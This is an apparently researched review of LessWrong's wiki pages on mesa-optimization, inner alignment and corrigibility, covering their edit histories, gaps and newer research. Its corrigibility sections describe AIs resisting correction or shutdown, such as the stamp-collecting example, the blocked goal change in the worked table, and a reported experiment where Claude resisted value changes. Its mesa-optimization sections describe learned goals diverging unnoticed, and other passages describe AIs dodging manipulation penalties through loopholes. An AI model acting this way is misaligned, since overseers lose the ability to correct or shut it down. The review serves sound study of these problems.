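The team's reasons also apply less neatly to wikis. The team wants readers to be able to take a post as testimony from a person who holds the beliefs in it and can answer questions about them. A lens by one author can meet that standard, but a page that ten people have edited has no single author. A moderator who partly disagreed with the announcement said that a writer mainly vouches that each statement is interesting and worth including. That reason fits shared pages better, because whoever adds a paragraph can vouch for it in this way even if other people wrote the rest.

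One author who used AI heavily suggested a tag to show how much AI had contributed to a post. A member of the team rejected the idea, because readers could not tell from a label on the whole post which statements expressed the author's own experience. Several users also complained that they could hardly tell the new AI blocks from ordinary text, since the main difference was the typeface.

The team does not appear to have announced any further changes to the wiki pages in 2026.

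## How good are the pages as a reference for alignment concepts?

LessWrong's pages on mesa-optimization, inner alignment and corrigibility cover three of the most discussed ideas in alignment research. All three give sound basic definitions, but the text of each is well behind the research in the posts listed on the same page. The mesa-optimization text came partly from the old wiki and the corrigibility text from Arbital, while users wrote the inner alignment text on the new site.

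### Mesa-optimization

Training a neural network is a kind of search. An algorithm such as gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to find a version that scores well on some measure. Mesa-optimization occurs when the resulting network also searches, for example by comparing possible plans and choosing the one that best serves a goal.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the word "mesa-optimizer" for the network that a training algorithm produces. They call the training algorithm the "base optimizer". They worry that the network's goal may call for the same behaviour as the developers' goal during training, so nobody notices the difference until later.

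The idea of a mesa-optimizer is older than the term. On the old wiki, the editor Issa Rice had written about "optimization daemons", which are optimizers that arise from heavy optimization pressure on a different system. In the edit history of the AI Alignment Forum's *Mesa-Optimization* page, Bloom seems to delete nearly all of Rice's text and then put most of it back. The deletion is probably an effect of the import, which placed the old wiki's revisions ahead of the tag's own short description. In the second edit, which was the actual merge, Bloom restored Rice's account of the idea's history and changed "daemons" to "mesa-optimizers" in the sentence about AI.

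That sentence was still misleading because it described the danger as an artificial general intelligence that might produce mesa-optimizers, whereas Hubinger and colleagues were worried about ordinary training algorithms producing them. The page also didn't link to their paper. Rob Bensinger of MIRI fixed both problems and left the edit note "No link to the Risks from Learned Optimization paper?!" His version adds that even if gradient descent is in some sense trying to do exactly what the developers want, the mesa-optimizer usually won't be trying to do that.

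The page's opening definition follows the paper's abstract almost word for word, but the page never explains what an optimizer is. Hubinger and colleagues define it as a system that searches internally for options that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A reader who doesn't know this definition can't judge whether a particular network is an optimizer.

It also raises a doubt about the page's main example, humans as mesa-optimizers produced by natural selection. People pursue goals other than reproduction, but presumably no part of the brain stores an explicit objective for the rest to maximize, so humans might not count under the strict definition.

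The user plex edited LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization* page on 20 September 2022. Another user changed it slightly in March 2023, and the wording was still the same in June 2026. By November somebody had reworded the lines on the idea's history, which mention Yudkowsky's article "Optimization daemons", published on Arbital in about 2016, and a 2003 mailing-list thread by Wei Dai. Since the Arbital import, LessWrong presumably has two pages on the same idea under different names. This does little harm as long as the newer page presents the older one as history.

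### Inner alignment

Hubinger and colleagues distinguished inner alignment from outer alignment. Inner alignment concerns whether a mesa-optimizer's own goal matches its training objective, while outer alignment is the problem of choosing an objective that captures what the developers want.

Suppose developers train a network to open chests in a game where chests are plentiful and keys are scarce. Collecting every key works well, so the network may learn to pursue keys as a goal. In a game full of keys, it might keep collecting them long after it has enough. The developers chose a reasonable objective, so outer alignment succeeded, but inner alignment failed.

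LessWrong's *Inner Alignment* page must have started on the new site, since the old wiki had no page on the subject. An early version defined inner alignment as the question of whether the model is trying to do what humans want. A user objected in the page's discussion that a model can faithfully pursue its training objective and still do the wrong thing because the developers chose a bad objective. The definition, which an editor removed, was also on the page for outer alignment, so it could hardly explain the difference between the two.

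The current text is more accurate. It quotes the paper's definition, though it slightly misstates the title as "Risk from Learned Optimization". It also explains goal misgeneralization, in which a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The user Dakara made the last edit on 30 December 2024.

One user in the discussion could not see how the inner alignment page differed from the one on mesa-optimization. Another guessed that the mesa-optimization page covered when mesa-optimizers arise and how to detect or prevent them, while the inner alignment page covered how to give them the right goal. That division is sensible and roughly fits the two texts, but taggers have not followed it. At least six of the top ten posts on the mesa-optimization list in June 2026 also had the Inner Alignment tag. Filan (2021), a podcast interview with Hubinger about the paper, is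 also on both lists. Many posts deserve both tags, but a reader who works through one list will already have seen much of the other.

A more serious problem is that the page's definition covers only models that are optimizers. A small network can learn to head for the nearest key without any internal search. It then fails in the way the page describes under goal misgeneralization, but it has no mesa-objective to align. LessWrong's own list of posts on inner alignment includes Matthew Barnett's 2020 post "Malign generalization without internal search".

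The page warns that the line between inner and outer failures is fuzzy, and that even experienced researchers often can't tell them apart. It recommends thinking about both together, but doesn't explain why researchers find the distinction hard to use. Readers have to turn to the listed posts for that. These include one by the user TurnTrout, whose title says the split turns one hard problem into "two extremely hard problems", and one by Rohin Shah on why people who sort failures this way are often confused.

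Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, instead saw the central problem as the lack of a convincing argument that a trained system contains no misaligned mesa-optimizer. On this view, developers have a problem even if their model turns out to be harmless, because they had no good reason to expect that. The page does not mention this view, although it lists Demski's post.

### Corrigibility

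A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down, and it does not deceive them or hide its thinking. This is hard to achieve because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist correction. The example in LessWrong's *Corrigibility* is an AI that collects stamps. If its developers changed it to collect bottle caps, it would end up with fewer stamps, so preventing the change would serve its current goal.

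Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. The page uses a weaker definition, under which a corrigible AI only has to refrain from interfering. An AI that would rebuild a broken shutdown button has a "stronger form" of corrigibility. The stated reason is that people might prefer an AI to be passive about its own shutdown. Yudkowsky and Soares helped write the paper and are the page's main editors, so the weaker definition looks deliberate.

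The best part of the page explains why two simple solutions fail. One is to make the AI unsure of its goal, so that it will listen to people. An AI that wants to make people happy might think that either opiates or stimulants make them happiest, without knowing which. If it gives people opiates and they resist, it concludes that the answer must be stimulants and switches drugs. It has learned from people's reactions, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off.

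The other solution is to penalize manipulation. An AI with a strong incentive to manipulate people would then look for another way to get the same result that doesn't technically count as manipulation. The page concludes that the aim should be an AI with no incentive to deceive, since one that has the incentive but can't act on it may eventually find a way.

The second half of the page is an unfinished draft. The section on utility indifference begins with the note "explain utility indifference", which nobody has acted on. Three other sections contain notes that they belong under limited AI. Since the import, someone has corrected "investigate" to "investigated" in one of those sections but did not remove the notes.

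The utility indifference section may also be wrong. It says the AI acts as if there were a fixed probability that someone will press the shutdown button, so it doesn't try to change that probability. A reader of Arbital's *Corrigibility* objected that the AI instead acts as if it were certain the button does nothing. This matters because an AI that expects the button to work might prepare for a shutdown, while one that thinks it does nothing would ignore it. LessWrong still has the account the reader objected to.

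LessWrong had its own text on corrigibility before it adopted Arbital's. Dakara added to it on 30 December 2024, the same day as the last edit to the inner alignment page. The old text appears in the history of the AI Alignment Forum's *Corrigibility* page as a lens called "LW Wiki". RobertM edited that lens on 19 February 2025, the day before the team announced the Arbital import.

An entry beside that edit records a deletion but doesn't make clear what was deleted. The page's entry on Longterm Wiki, an outside reference site, is titled *Corrigibility Tag* and includes a copy from March 2026 that shows no "LW Wiki" tab. The team probably kept the old text as a lens only briefly, or hid it from the start. Two users made five small edits to Arbital's text in the month after the import, the last on 23 March 2025. The page was still at that version in August 2026.

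### Yudkowsky's challenge

In June 2022 Yudkowsky challenged readers to write a "corrigibility tag", a list of design principles for a limited AI that could carry out a single task without destroying the world. He was writing his own list and wanted readers to produce a better one before he published his, in a day or so. He had recently published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and the top-rated comment claimed that many other people could have written it. Yudkowsky did not think much of tests of whether others could do such work, but people had asked why he didn't set one.

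Yudkowsky's list was for a story he was writing online with a co-author. Writers of such stories call each instalment a tag, which explains the challenge's name. A commenter pointed out that the challenge had nothing to do with LessWrong's tags.

The challenge drew 70 comments. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit wrote a long list of ideas in about 40 minutes. He suggested giving the AI a small penalty for every step of reasoning, so that it would not think more than a task required, and hiding tripwires in parts of the world unrelated to the task, with a heavy penalty for disturbing them. Someone else proposed that the AI should prefer actions it could undo, and tried to define "undo" so that the rule would not make the AI useless.

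Paul Christiano doubted the exercise was useful. He thought a list of behaviours such as "shuts down when asked" was at the wrong level, and that researchers should look for features of a system's design or training that produce such behaviour. He also expected people to disagree about which entries were good, mainly as a matter of taste.

Christiano suggested that corrigible behaviour might be easy for an AI to learn, because a clear gap separates it from dangerous behaviour. An AI can earn high ratings from people by doing a task well or by deceiving them completely, but a half-successful deception gets a bad rating. If nothing in between scores well, a model can tell the two apart without a precise definition. Another commenter wondered whether the gap would still exist in the real world, where an AI has many more ways to act and might find a path around it.

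None of this appears in the text of the wiki page, although the page's list of posts includes the challenge, Yudkowsky's finished list and a later summary of Kulveit's answer. The text does not even mention myopia (making an AI care only about immediate results), which Yudkowsky gave in the challenge as an example of the kind of principle he wanted.

### Old texts and newer research

The page also lacks a recent method that involves myopia. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, presents a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible one. The AI scores each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the AI could reject all changes to that goal without penalty.

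Suppose an AI would score 10 points on its goal if it worked undisturbed. There is an even chance that people will change its goal first, in which case it would score nothing on the original goal. It could block the change, but this would take effort worth 1 point.

| Action | Score under the original goal | Score under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work and allow the change | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | 10 |
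| Block the change, then work | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The AI should block the change under the original goal, but doing so under the transformed goal wastes effort, because the score already assumes that no change will happen. The AI must also be myopic, so that it does not accept a lower score now to get higher scores later.

The researchers found that the method produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid puzzles and in language models whose prompts described the goal. These results don't settle whether training a very capable AI this way would work. But the page treats the search for suitable preferences as an open problem and doesn't mention any such attempt.

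The mesa-optimization text has a similar gap. The newest research it describes is the 2019 paper, and it doesn't discuss whether real models optimize internally. Wikipedia's *Mesa-optimization* covers later work on transformers, the type of network behind language models. In one study, a simplified transformer learned to perform a step of gradient descent internally, at least for certain kinds of data. LessWrong's list of posts includes arguments on both sides of the question, such as "Powerful mesa-optimisation is already here" and "No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space", both from 2023.

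The inner alignment list is the most current of the three. In October 2026 its sixth entry was a post from January on how training a model on examples of well-behaved AI reduces misalignment, and a July post on making trained models generalize better appeared further down. The page's own text was then almost two years old and discussed no experiments.

The corrigibility text is also the least balanced. It presents MIRI's case against relying on an AI's uncertainty about its goals, without naming the other side of the dispute, CHAI, or giving its reply. CHAI, the alignment group led by Stuart Russell at Berkeley, wants AI systems to optimize human preferences while staying unsure what they are, so that the systems have a reason to defer to people. MIRI answers that an AI will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated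 Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) that he had struggled with MIRI's article on this "for a really long time".

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Max Harms proposed giving an AI corrigibility as its only goal and no moral values. Other approaches usually treat corrigibility as a limit on an AI's pursuit of other goals. The page's text doesn't describe his proposal, but its list of posts includes his series about it and a later post in which he describes "serious flaws" in the idea.

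A reader who wants to know what researchers disagree about therefore has to use the lists, which are hard to navigate. Harms numbered the chapters of his series, but chapter 2 is 3rd in the list, chapter 0 is 10th and chapter 1 is below 80th. Soares's 2014 post introducing corrigibility to LessWrong is more than a hundred places down. On the mesa-optimization page, the 2019 chapter that defines inner alignment fell from 11th place around the end of 2022 to 40th in June 2026. Raemon had expected such disorder on pages with few relevance votes.

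The same list had 20 posts from 2025 and 2026. Thirteen of them had one point of karma, and only two had more than five. One of the 20, called "Untitled Draft", was also on the corrigibility list. Any established user could vote many such posts off the list, so hardly anyone seems to be checking it.

### Use outside LessWrong

Even so, other references rely on these pages. In June 2025, the first two sources in Wikipedia's article on mesa-optimization were the Alignment Forum's page and GreaterWrong's copy of it, cited with different dates. The article did not cite the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, the same omission that Bensinger had complained about on LessWrong.

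Longterm Wiki cites the corrigibility page in two of its articles and recommends it as an entry point to the subject. It rates the page's credibility at three out of five, but that rating is for the Alignment Forum as a whole, not the page's text.

The pages may be too difficult for beginners. The user brook wrote *Mesa-Optimization: Explain it like I'm 10 Edition* (2023) because the existing written explanations were not simple enough for a broad audience. Brook did praise a video by Robert Miles that LessWrong's page links to.

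After an experiment in which the AI model Claude resisted attempts to change its values, critics complained that alignment researchers would have raised the alarm whatever the result. Alexander replied with a link to the "2015 AI alignment wiki entry on corrigibility", presumably Arbital's, to show that researchers had worried about exactly this for almost a decade. The entry's age made it stronger evidence than an up-to-date page would have been. But in Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* he admitted that the link was "more of a point-winning exercise" than a way to convince anyone, and wrote a new explanation.
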